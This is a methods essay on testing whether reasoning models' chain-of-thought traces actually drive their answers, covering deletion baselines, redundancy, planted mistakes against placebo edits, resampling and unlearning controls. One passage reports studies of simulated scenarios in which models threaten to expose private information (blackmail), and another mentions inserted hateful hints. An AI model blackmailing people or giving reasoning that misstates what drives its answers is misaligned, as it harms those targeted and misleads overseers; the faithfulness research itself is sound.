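ICE matches the random selections to the chosen text in size, but not in position or content. Position matters because the later steps of a trace often have no effect on the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically switched sharply, often within a single step, from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer. Steps after this commitment boundary did not change the answer's probability. Stopping there shortened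 traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance.

Suppose a ten-step trace crosses the boundary at step 6, so the first six steps matter equally and the last four are idle. A method that always picks one of the first six will seem better than chance, because on average four in ten random deletions fall on idle steps. But the method has found only the boundary, and it can't tell one useful step from another. A researcher can remove this advantage by drawing the random deletions from the first six steps too.

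Differences in content can also confound the comparison. "Let me think about this carefully" and "180 / 60 = 3" are both one step, but only the second contains a result. If a method mostly selects steps with numbers, comparing those steps with all the others mainly tests whether numbers matter. A more informative test would compare each selected calculation with other calculations of similar length, and exclude any step that states the final answer from both groups.

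This matching leaves few deletions to choose from, and short traces have few to begin with. A six-step trace allows only six single deletions. If the chosen step has the largest effect, it ranks first of six, so p can't fall below 1/6. Asking the model more often makes each effect more precise but doesn't add any deletions. (As with shuffles, a test of whether one particular deletion changes the answers doesn't have this limit.)

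Drawing 50 random deletions from only six steps can make the p-value misleadingly small. If the draws exclude the chosen step, they repeat each of the other five about ten times. If deleting the chosen step has the largest effect, its p-value is then 1/51, or about 0.02, even though a step picked at random has a one in six chance of having the largest effect. The film example has the same problem, because five words contain only ten different pairs.

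Deleting two steps at a time from a six-step trace gives 15 possible selections and a minimum p of 0.067. Combining traces lowers the minimum further. If the chosen step ranks first in each of two six-step traces, the combined p is 1/36, or 0.028. A researcher can therefore use many short traces to evaluate a method for choosing steps, but can rarely draw conclusions about the step chosen in a single trace.

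### When either of two steps is enough

Deleting one step at a time can also make a faithful trace look unfaithful. Suppose the train trace contains the step "180 / 60 = 3, so the journey takes three hours", followed by the check "three hours at 60 km an hour is 180 km, so three hours is right". The model may use both steps, but either is enough to reach the answer, so deleting only one may not change it. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers "three hours" in this case and in one where it needs both steps.

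| Steps present | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 95% |
| First only | 95% | 20% |
| Second only | 95% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% |

When either step is enough, deleting one changes nothing, so both have a necessity of zero. Deleting both lowers the probability by 75 points. A researcher who tried only single deletions would wrongly conclude that neither the calculation nor the check affects the answer. When both steps are needed, deleting either one has the full effect.

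In *The illusion of reasoning*, Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that redundant reasoning could look decorative, but argue that high sufficiency makes this explanation unlikely for most models. However, redundancy predicts high sufficiency. In the example, each step alone produces the original answer 95% of the time. High sufficiency with low necessity could mean that the steps duplicate one another, or that the model can answer from the question alone. A question-only control separates these explanations, provided the model gives a readable answer.

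Redundancy could also explain why so few single steps seem to matter in long traces. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted individual steps from four models' solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and had a judge model produce an answer from the remaining steps. For every model and difficulty level, more than 90% of the deletions did not change the judge's answer. This shows that another model can usually reach the same answer without a given step, but not that the model that wrote the trace didn't use that step.

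Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted steps cumulatively instead. They used only mathematics problems that a model usually failed without a reasoning trace, removed steps that stated the answer, and cut each trace at the point where it first became sufficient. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one after another, keeping each deletion only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and the remaining text was reasonably natural for the model to write.

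The comparison covered three orders of deletion across five models and two sets of problems. Random order left 22% to 33% of the steps. An order based on the model's internal activity left fewer steps than random order in nine of the ten comparisons, usually by 2 to 4 percentage points. The AI judge Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps by reading them, and its order left more steps than random order in all ten. Without the random baseline, the judge's result of 31% to 43% could have been mistaken for a successful selection of the important steps.

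Cumulative deletion finds a small set of steps that is enough to preserve the answer, but the model may still have used the deleted steps. In the train example, the procedure deletes whichever of the two steps it tries first and must then keep the other, so trying them in the opposite order would swap their labels.

### Testing a step in two contexts

*Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a score that accounts for redundancy. In a post about the work, Zhao and colleagues distinguish "and" steps, which determine the answer together with earlier steps, from "or" steps, which duplicate what earlier steps provide. A necessity test detects "and" steps but can miss "or" steps.

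Their True Thinking Score therefore tests each step twice, once after the original earlier steps and once after versions of those steps with small random changes to the numbers. In each context, they compare the original step with a version whose numbers they have also changed. They stop the trace immediately after the step, add "The final result is", and read off the probability of y*, the answer the model gives after its full trace. This gives two effects:

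E₁ = P(y* | original context, original step) − P(y* | original context, changed step),

E₀ = P(y* | changed context, original step) − P(y* | changed context, changed step).

The score is the average of their sizes, ignoring the sign:

TTS = ½(|E₁| + |E₀|).

For the second step in the train example, assume that changing a step's numbers has the same effect as deleting it. If either step is enough, E₁ = 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 and E₀ = 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If both are needed, E₁ = 0.75 and E₀ = 0. The score is 0.375 in both cases, whereas necessity alone would be zero in the first case. Redundancy no longer masks the first step's effect either, because stopping the trace removes the check that comes after it.

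Even with this correction, many steps had almost no measurable effect. On MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. On AIME, only 6.4% of the steps from a seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored above 0.3. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the score helps identify which steps matter. But Nikankin and colleagues could remove most steps in random order, so removing a random half would be a useful further comparison.

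A low score still isn't proof that the model ignores a step. The question stays intact in both contexts, so if the model can solve the problem from the question alone, every step may score near zero even if the model normally uses the trace. The score can also miss more complicated redundancy. Suppose three steps provide separate clues and any two are enough. The third step adds nothing when the first two are intact and isn't enough by itself when both are damaged, so its score is zero, although it would decide the answer if exactly one of the others were damaged. Damaging random subsets of the earlier steps would reveal this, but would take many more runs.

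High scores also need a baseline, because almost any edit moves the model's probabilities slightly. The score ignores the sign of these movements, so small ones in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. A threshold of 0.005 would be easier to justify if the same procedure usually produced scores below it when applied to numbers that play no part in the solution.

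## Planted mistakes compared with harmless edits

A planted mistake keeps a step in the trace but makes its claim false. This tests whether the answer depends on what the trace says more directly than deleting the step, which removes the claim and leaves a gap. Suppose the 180 km train journey starts at 9:00 and the question asks for the arrival time. A researcher could change "180 / 60 = 3, so the journey takes three hours" to "180 / 60 = 4, so the journey takes four hours". A model that relies on this step should answer 13:00 instead of 12:00.

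The edit also contradicts the question, may conflict with later steps, and puts a sentence in the trace that the model would rarely write. Any of these could change the answer, so the researcher needs a placebo edit for comparison. A suitable placebo is "180 / 60 = 3, hence the trip takes three hours", which makes two small changes to the same step and keeps its meaning.

### Subtracting the placebo

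The effect of the mistake is the difference between two flip rates:

effect = P(answer changes | mistake) − P(answer changes | placebo).

In an invented example, a model answers 200 four-option questions immediately after reading each version of its trace, and the researcher compares every answer with one from an earlier run. Rerunning the unaltered trace changes 12 answers (6%), the placebo changes 22 (11%) and the mistake changes 62 (31%). The mistake's effect relative to the placebo is therefore 20 points. If 18 answers changed under both edits, 44 changed only with the mistake and 4 only with the placebo, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points. Comparing the mistake with the rerun baseline would have given 25 points, including 5 that come from disturbing the text.

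The two edits must be in the same place because models can be more sensitive to some parts of a trace than others, as Garcia's experiments showed. If a researcher planted mistakes in the last step and placebos in the first, any difference in their effects could come entirely from position. If the researcher carries the mistake through the later steps to keep the trace consistent, they have to reword those steps in the placebo version too.

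Subtraction works poorly when the placebo itself changes many answers, so a placebo that changes fewer answers gives a better estimate. Suppose any disturbance changes half of the answers, and the false claim changes half of the rest. The mistake then changes 75% of answers and the placebo 50%. Subtraction gives an effect of 25 points, even though the false claim changed half of the answers it could still affect.

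### Placebos that are not harmless

Paraphrasing is the most common placebo, but it can change how a model reasons. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited traces from nine open models at five points and let each model continue its own edited trace. The models usually recovered, even from false statements and random characters, but paraphrasing, which the researchers had classed as benign, lowered accuracy. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to help models catch errors.

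The paraphrases also rewrote the whole trace up to the chosen point, while the planted mistakes changed only the latest step. Subtracting one result from the other would therefore compare edits of very different sizes.

A paraphrase can also add a hint. In one published example, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times the number. The original trace writes the number as 10a + b and includes the question of whether there is a simpler way. The paraphrase supplies the simpler way, which is to call the number N and use N directly. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with their originals by hand, but a change like this is easy to miss because every statement in the new version is true.

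If the original trace contains an error, the paraphrasing model may correct it. The answer may then change from wrong to right, which raises the placebo's flip rate and makes the planted mistake's effect look smaller. Hiding the question from the paraphrasing model, as Lanham and colleagues did, lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, because traces often restate the problem.

The planted mistake also needs checking. In the same published example, the "wrong" step says that the new number is 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original. Both statements are correct and lead to the right answer, 64. If many planted mistakes are true, the models will seem more robust than they are.

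Some placebos damage the task itself. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tests whether small code models repair programs better when the prompt describes the errors. Its placebo keeps the description's structure but removes its content. The pilot version had what the paper calls a "destroyed-task defect", which a registered amendment addressed. Another condition uses a realistic error description from a different task. A similar control for reasoning traces would replace a step with one of similar form from another question, but that step could introduce a false claim.

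A model's answer can also stay the same after a placebo because the model ignored the edit. When Jin and colleagues edited the premises of 345 logic puzzles, a latent-reasoning model got 96.81% right when the edit preserved the correct answer and 20.87% when the edit changed it. The first figure shows that editing did not cause a general breakdown. But a model that ignored every edit and repeated its original answers would produce much the same results. Unless a mistake in the same place changes the answer, a stable answer after a placebo is not good evidence that the model tolerates rewording.

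In Lanham and colleagues' test, the model continues writing after a planted mistake, so it may also correct the mistake. Von Recum and colleagues found that noise and misleading edits could lengthen traces by more than 200%, as models noticed the problem and worked around it. A model that writes three times as much to reach the same answer hasn't ignored the edit, so recording the extra length helps distinguish models that ignore an edit from those that correct it.

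### Recent studies of planted mistakes

*Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (Saffarini, 2026) tested eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models on 30 problems. Each trace received four kinds of corruption in turn: an arithmetic error, a reversed inference, a swapped fact and a deleted step. The model then gave two answers, one that followed the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. Over 1,320 trials, the pooled faithfulness score was 56.1%. Scores were 35% to 42% for the smallest models, 50% to 59% for older ones and 67% to 69% for the newest.

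Saffarini describes no harmless edit, so it is unclear how much of the 56.1% depends on the errors' content. Asking for an answer that follows the corrupted reasoning also partly tests how well a model follows instructions. Newer models are generally better at this, which could explain part of their higher scores. The four corruptions also differ in kind, since a deleted step doesn't point to any particular wrong answer.

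Saffarini's companion paper, *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, reports that the models said a corrupted trace contained an error in only 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without one. A placebo would be useful here too, because if models also reported errors in 4% of harmlessly edited traces, the 4.1% figure would not be evidence of detection.

*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) offers a way to measure the effect of instructions, using models that answer questions about medical images. Each model receives the same edited text in two prompts. One labels the text as evidence, while the other puts it where the model's own reasoning would go and has the model write only the answer. The difference between the two faithfulness scores measures how much the result depends on how the text is presented. This controls for deference to outside evidence, but the researcher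 still needs a placebo with each prompt to control for disruption.

Some studies test both planted mistakes and paraphrases. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measures how well each test agrees with annotated labels of whether individual traces are faithful, using Cohen's kappa on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. On AQuA algebra problems, planted mistakes scored higher than paraphrasing for all four models, with scores of 10.7 to 54.0 compared with 1.5 to 35.6. But the benchmark treats the tests as competing detectors and doesn't subtract one result from the other. Agreement with annotators also doesn't establish that an answer causally depends on a trace.

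Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, came closer to a matched comparison. They corrupted one step in traces for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the margin m by which the model's score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one. Their measure is

NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|.

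A value of 100 means the corruption removed the whole margin. The researchers kept a corrupted trace only if its length changed by no more than two tokens and the text did not become much less probable. They also generated paraphrases as controls but did not apply these limits to them, and the paper reports no scores for the paraphrases.

The missing scores matter because Ye and colleagues also removed every step after the corrupted one. Suppose the margin is 10 with the full trace and 1 when the trace stops after a wrong step, so NLDD is 90. If the margin is 4 when the trace stops after a harmless paraphrase of the same step, NLDD for the paraphrase is 60, and only 30 points come from the mistake. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the trace makes low scores harder to interpret, but it also makes high scores harder to interpret.

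Results from *LIFT* suggest that the cut could matter a great deal. On school arithmetic, replacing a step with an irrelevant fact and keeping the later steps lowered the log-probability of Mistral-7B's answer by 1.10 on average. Removing the step and everything after it lowered the log-probability by 3.95. The first change makes the answer about 3 times less likely and the second about 52 times. (*LIFT* has no harmless edit either. When selecting training data, it discards scores above 8, because the text in those cases is typically incoherent.)

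The cut also leaves the corrupted step at the end of the trace, where small models often copy what they read. If the step comes late in an arithmetic solution, it may contain the final result. This could help explain why Ye and colleagues found the largest effects late in the trace. They put the peak at 70% to 85% of its length, although the positions in their table range from 63% (step 5 of 8) to 100% (step 16 of 16).

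Ye and colleagues' most surprising result is also hard to interpret without a placebo. On logic problems about invented creatures, Gemma-2-9B was 99% accurate but had an NLDD of −52.5, meaning that its margin grew after the corruption. They conclude that the trace is a rationalisation that distracts the model from an answer it has already computed. But shortening the trace might have raised the margin by itself, and a change this large in either direction means that the trace's text does affect the model.

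### Inserted hints

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* inserts a new thought into the trace instead of corrupting an existing one. It asks three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and adds a sentence to the trace saying that the model should avoid an item it nearly always includes, such as Einstein. The chosen items appeared in more than 99% of ordinary responses, but in 7% to 44% of responses with the added sentence, depending on the model and the sentence used.

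The paper compares the hint only with no insertion, not with a neutral sentence of the same length. General disruption is still an unlikely explanation, because it would have to remove the one item named in the hint. A good placebo would be a hint to avoid someone who rarely makes the list. If Einstein stayed on the list, the omission would depend on the name rather than on the presence of a prohibition.

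The larger problem is that the hint states the desired outcome, so a model that drops Einstein may be obeying an instruction without using any reasoning. The experiment gave either a mild reason for the omission, such as pseudoscientists misusing Einstein's name, or an outburst of hatred towards humans. For Qwen3-235B, the named items appeared in 7.1% of responses with the mild reason and 8.1% with the hateful one. The reason hardly mattered, which is some evidence that the model was following the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 kept the items more often with the mild reason (43.6% against 26.4%), but the hateful version also repeated the prohibition more forcefully.

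The hint also worked outside the trace. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the same text removed Abraham Lincoln from a list of presidents whether it appeared in the user's message, the system instructions or the trace. The model described the source of the decision differently in each case. The insertions therefore show that text in the trace can control an answer, but they provide little evidence about whether the model depends on steps that lead to a conclusion.

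### Counting only the answers that follow the mistake

A stricter test predicts where the answer should go. The researcher works out the answer that the planted mistake implies, called the target here, and counts only the answers that move to it. The directional effect is

D = P(target | mistake) − P(target | placebo).

In the example of 200 questions, the mistake changed 62 answers. Suppose 45 of them moved to the target, compared with 7 of the 22 that changed after the placebo. Then D = (45 − 7) / 200 = 19 points, and nearly all of the 20-point effect comes from answers that followed the mistake. If only 20 of the 62 had moved to the target, D would be 6.5 points, although the flip rates would be the same. In that case, the mistake probably disrupted the model in some way that the placebo did not match.

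Some changed answers will match the target by chance. If a changed answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options, about 21 of the 62 will match. With K options, the expected share is 1/(K − 1). But wrong options are rarely equally plausible, and researchers tend to choose plausible ones as targets. The placebo gives a better estimate because it measures how often answers move to the same target when nothing in the trace points to it.

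If a question has only two options, every changed answer matches the target, so this test adds no information beyond the flip rate. With free numerical answers, the chance rate is usually close to zero unless the target is also a common error. For example, 23 would be a poor target if people and models often get 23 by forgetting to carry a digit.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) prompts a rewriting model to introduce exactly one mistake, make the false value match a plausible wrong option, and keep the rest of the wording. This prompt suits the test well, but it puts the wrong option in the trace, where the tested model may copy it. A better mistake changes an intermediate value and leaves the implied answer unstated. If the train trace stops after "the journey takes four hours", the target of 13:00 appears nowhere in the text. A model that answers 13:00 must have added four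 hours to the departure time.

Directional scoring can miss cases where the answer does depend on the reasoning trace. A model might use the false number and then make an arithmetic error, or notice the contradiction and give a third answer. Researchers should report such answers separately, as they should when they replace an answer line.

### Resampling a step

Planted mistakes and placebos both add text written by the researcher or another model, which may be unlike what the tested model would write. One alternative is to replace a step with something the tested model itself might have written at that point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure a sentence's importance this way. They keep the sentences before it, have the model write a new sentence and continue to an answer, and repeat this many times. They then compare these answers with those the model gives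 after the original sentence.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, give the formula

importance = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)],

where P(a) is the share of answers equal to a when the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and Q(a) is the share when the original stays. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They count a new sentence as different if its similarity to the original, calculated from numerical representations of the two sentences, is below the median. If the model answers "yes" 90% of the time after the original sentence and 60% of the time after different ones, the importance is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.31, using natural logarithms.

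This score also needs a null baseline. It can't be negative, so sampling noise pushes it above zero even if the sentence has no effect. With 100 answers in each group, the average score under the null is about 0.01 for two options and about 0.05 for six. A researcher can estimate this baseline by pooling the answers, splitting them at random into groups of the original sizes and recomputing the score.

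Resampling also provides a natural placebo, since some of the new sentences will paraphrase the original. The paraphrases and the sentences with a different meaning all come from the same model at the same point in the same trace, so comparing the answers that follow each group would isolate the effect of changing the meaning better than a comparison with the original alone.

Macar and colleagues found that testing a trace with artificial edits can underestimate its influence. They used simulated scenarios in which models sometimes threaten to expose private information, and inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces changed the outcome little on average. Resampled sentences, which the model itself had generated at that point with the same intended meaning, had larger effects, and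 some kinds eliminated the threats. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of handwritten insertions had no visible effect on the nearby text, compared with 11.4% of resampled ones.

Off-distribution text can bias a test because it may disrupt the model, which inflates the flip rate, or the model may disregard it, which lowers the rate. A placebo corrects for the first problem but not the second. Comparing resampled sentences with stock ones is also imperfect, because a resampled sentence may refer to details of the situation that a stock sentence omits, and those details could account for some of its extra influence.

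Resampling and planting a mistake measure different things. Resampling measures how much the outcome depends on the model writing a particular sentence instead of its usual alternatives, with the rest of the trace free to change, so it covers the writing stage as well as the readout. A sentence such as "180 / 60 = 3" may have almost no importance by this measure, because the model would nearly always write the same result or soon recover it. The same model might still follow a planted "180 / 60 = 4" to the wrong arrival time.

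This difference may explain one of the main findings of *Thought Anchors*. In two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence than sentences that did calculations or recalled facts. A plan has several reasonable alternatives, while a calculation has only one correct result. The finding shows where a model's reasoning could have gone another way, but the answer may still depend on the calculations.

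A model may also repeat a removed idea later in the trace, which hides the idea's influence. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays absent. With this correction, statements about self-preservation had a negligible effect on blackmail (scores of about 0.001 to 0.003), while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger one. The larger effect is partly a result of the method, because a trace that ends in blackmail usually contains a plan for it. Keeping only traces without a plan therefore comes close to selecting traces that don't end in blackmail.

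### Selecting questions by whether the answer was correct

Many studies of planted mistakes select by outcome more openly, by testing only questions the model first answered correctly. The usual reason is that a planted mistake can't make an answer wrong if it already was. But Pan and Pan found that this selection can shift the results.

Their formula for the shift, Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1), follows from the definitions. A is 1 for an appropriate change and C is 1 for a correct original answer, and each is otherwise 0. Over all questions, the response rate is E[A], the average of A. Among the correctly answered questions, it is the share with both A = 1 and C = 1 divided by the share with C = 1, or E[AC] / E[C]. The difference is

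E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

The last step uses the definition of covariance and the fact that the average of C is the probability that C equals 1. The result is an identity, so it holds for any model, task and kind of edit.

Pan and Pan's main experiment gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, with these results:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
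|---|---|---|
| Appropriate change after the edit | 299 | 208 |
| No appropriate change | 216 | 277 |

The response rate over all problems is (299 + 208) / 1,000 = 50.7%. Among the 515 problems with a correct original answer, it is 299 / 515 = 58.1%. The difference is the 7.4-point gap mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval of 4.3 to 10.4 points. The formula gives the same figure, since the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the intervals for the two smallest gaps included zero.

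Selecting only correctly answered questions can also lower the score. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to half of the questions, so it always gets them right and never responds to a planted mistake. On the other half it relies on its trace, gets half right and always responds. The true response rate is 50%, but the rate among correct answers is 33%, because selection removes only questions on which the model uses its trace. The direction of the bias therefore depends on why the model gets questions right.

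Adjusting for difficulty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Pan and Pan reweighted the correctly answered problems to match the full set in the number of editable operations. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, depending on the method.

Stricter problem selection can also confound comparisons between models. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine of their models had solved, including one with 1.5 billion parameters. These problems were probably easy for the models with 32 billion parameters, which might not have needed their traces to solve them. This could partly explain why larger models recovered better from edits. A control that gives the models only the question would help show how much.

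The size of Pan and Pan's gap may not carry over to tests of written traces, because their edits change the problem. They overwrite an intermediate value in the task, for example by stating that the third quantity is 12, and the model solves the new version from the beginning. The original, edited and placebo versions are each run separately. (They used the placebo to validate the problems and report no placebo rates for individual models.) An appropriate change therefore means that the model solved the edited problem. A and C both measure success at arithmetic, so they should have some positive covariance if some problems are harder than others.

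A model could therefore pass this test without depending on anything it wrote. The 50.7% measures how often GLM-5.3 responded correctly to a changed problem, not how often the written trace determined its answer.

To estimate that, a researcher would leave the question alone, plant the mistake in a stored trace, and have the model read the trace and answer. Directional scoring can include questions the model originally got wrong, because the researcher calculates the target answer by following the altered step through the rest of the trace's argument, even if that argument was already mistaken.

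## Controls when the model is retrained or edited

Changing the text of a trace doesn't remove what the model already knows. If a researcher deletes the sentence "Refract means to bend light", the model may supply the fact from memory. Some tests therefore change the model instead. Researchers train it to forget something its trace says, or train new models on traces that make no sense, and then look at the answers.

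Retraining or editing a model can change answers that have nothing to do with the purpose of the change, so comparing the changed model with the original isn't enough. The comparison model should go through the same kind and amount of training, with only the feature under test removed.

| Comparison model | What it keeps | What it removes | What stays confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to forget an irrelevant step | The training method, number of edits and length of the step | The step's topic and claim | Some sentences disturb the model more than others |
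| Trained to forget a word-shuffled step | The step's words | Their order | The model may still recover the claim |
| Trained on answers without traces | Questions and answers | All trace text | Length, and the amount of text to learn from |
| Trained on swapped traces | The form and length of real traces | The link between trace and question | The model can learn to ignore traces |
| Retrained with a new random seed | Data and method | The original random choices | Nothing, since it measures only training noise |

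### Training a model to forget one step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, had four small open models write traces for multiple-choice questions. They split each trace into sentences and, for each sentence, trained a fresh copy of the model to forget it. The training lowers the probability of the sentence's content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers. For a word y that follows the text x, the quantity to minimise is

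(2/β) log(1 + [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)]^β),

where p_old and p_new are the word's probabilities before and after the change, and β is 0.1. This quantity levels off as the word becomes improbable, which helps to keep the training from wrecking the model. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions on four sentences from other traces.

The edited model then answers the question without a trace. If forgetting any one sentence changes the answer, Tutek and colleagues count the whole trace as faithful. They use only questions that the original model answers the same way with and without a trace, because they hypothesize that it reasons the same way in both cases.

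The test measures whether the knowledge stated in the trace also supports the model's direct answer. Because the model gives that answer without a trace, this isn't faithfulness in the sense used here. The test also excludes questions where writing a trace changes the answer, which is where the trace most clearly has an effect.

Making LLaMA-3 8B forget a reasoning step changed its answer to 39.6% of the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, while planting a mistake in the trace changed 16.2%. Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests that alter the trace's text may underestimate faithfulness. They also checked for side effects and found that the model's score on MMLU, a set of general exam questions, hardly changed and that 98.3% of its answers to 20 other science questions stayed the same after each edit.

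### Why counting any change inflates the score

A side effect on 1.7% of answers sounds negligible, but the test gives each question many chances to change. The training runs for five rounds per sentence, and a change after any round of any sentence is enough. If each check has a probability ε of changing the answer by accident, and the m checks are independent, the share of questions that change is

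1 − (1 − ε)^m.

If each check has a 2% chance of changing the answer regardless of what the steps say, five sentences checked over five rounds (25 checks) will change the answers to about 40% of questions. With ten sentences, the figure is 64%. LLaMA-3 8B's traces for the science questions averaged 4.4 sentences, or about 22 checks, so a rate of 1.7% would by itself change about 31% of the answers.

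The true figure is probably lower because the checks aren't independent. Each round continues from the one before, and some answers are much easier to change than others. The calculation still shows that a large effect on the final score is possible even when specificity is close to 100%.

The rule also distorts comparisons between models. Forgetting a single step changed the answer 23.8% of the time for LLaMA-3.2 3B and 23.3% for Mistral-7B. But LLaMA looks much more faithful when scored per question, at 64.4% compared with Mistral's 40.0%, mainly because its traces averaged 7.3 sentences and Mistral's averaged 3.7.

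Later studies have kept the method. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the same any-step rule, and *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) also unlearns one step at a time.

### Training a model to forget something else

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) added the missing controls in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. In one, the model forgets an irrelevant sentence from another trace that is similar in length to the real step and shares as few content words with it as possible. In the other, the model forgets the real step with its words shuffled. Both controls use the same any-change rule as the real test, so the rule inflates their results in the same way. The table shows the percentage of questions whose answer changed,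 averaged over four datasets.

| Model | Real step | Irrelevant step | Word-shuffled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 67.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 22.8 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

For the 8B model, unlearning an irrelevant sentence produced about three fifths of the original score. In one example, the model's answer to a question about refraction changed after it unlearned a sentence about how long something takes to decompose. Scores for real steps and both controls also rose with the number of sentences in the trace, as expected under the any-change rule.

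Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract each control's score from the score for the real step, as with a placebo edit. For the 8B model, the difference is 14.2 points with the irrelevant step as the control and 11.6 with the shuffled step. The shuffled step is the stricter control because it also removes the effect of forgetting the step's vocabulary. That effect can be large. On the science questions, the 3B model changed 36.4% of its answers after forgetting an irrelevant step, 56.6% after a shuffled step and 68.2% after the real one. Nearly two thirds of the apparent effect of the content therefore came from the words alone.

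For the 70B model, almost nothing remains after subtraction. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, both controls changed more answers than the real step (29.7% against 25.0%). Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer. They also reused the 8B model's learning rates, which control how strongly training changes the model, so the 70B model may also have forgotten the real steps less thoroughly.

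Subtracting a control's effect may not remove only the side effects. A model may infer the original claim from the shuffled words, and subtracting that control would then also remove part of the effect being measured. Sentences of the same length may also change the parameters by different amounts. The model wrote the real step itself, while both controls are improbable at that point in the trace, so training on them may have a different effect.

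Their checks only partly answer these doubts. Forgetting an irrelevant step lowered the real step's probability by only 11% as much as forgetting the real step did. This shows that the control mostly left the real step intact, but not that it disturbed the rest of the model as much as forgetting the real step did. They also report that the controls mostly left more than 95% of unrelated answers unchanged, but that range is too wide to establish a good match. With 22 independent checks, a 1% rate of accidental changes would change 20% of answers, and a 4% rate would change 59%.

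A control at several training strengths would also help to interpret the correlation of 0.89 that Tutek and colleagues found between their score and how thoroughly the model forgot the step. They took this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful, but stronger training also does more damage, which alone could produce a similar correlation. In a trial on 30 science questions, the weakest setting changed 10% of Mistral's answers and no unrelated ones, while the strongest changed 97%, along with about a quarter of the unrelated answers.

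### Training on broken traces

Other researchers train models on traces that don't belong to the questions. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, researchers trained small models from scratch on generated grade-school mathematics problems of up to 15 operations, in which a program can check every step. For one model, they gave each problem the trace of an unrelated problem but kept the correct answer. This model still solved 82% of new problems within the training range, although it never wrote a valid trace.

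Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had earlier done the same with mazes. Their traces were logs of a standard search algorithm exploring the maze, and the answer was a path to the goal. They trained small models from scratch and also fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both studies. The branching mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes, and the corridor mazes come from a generator that favours long corridors.

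| Test | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, up to 15 operations | 100.0 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| Arithmetic, 15 operations | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| Arithmetic, 20 operations | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| Branching mazes, from scratch | 79.9 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Corridor mazes, from scratch | 54.0 | 52.6 | 0.0 |
| Branching mazes, Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| Corridor mazes, Qwen3-8B | 99.3 | 76.6 | 78.2 |

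The model trained on swapped traces solved 82% of the problems, but a model trained on answers alone (last column) solved 88%, so the swapped traces gave no sign of helping. Most of these problems were short enough to solve without written steps. On problems with 20 operations, the models trained on swapped traces or no traces scored little better than the 15% they would get by always answering 0, while training on correct traces raised accuracy to 83%.

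The result on mazes was different when the models were trained from scratch. Training on swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, as much as training on correct traces did. The benefit of training on traces therefore doesn't have to come from their meaning. The swapped traces may have helped by giving the model more computation before its answer, as filler text can. They also gave it more to learn from, since a search log for the wrong maze still shows which cells are next to each other. Training another model on filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

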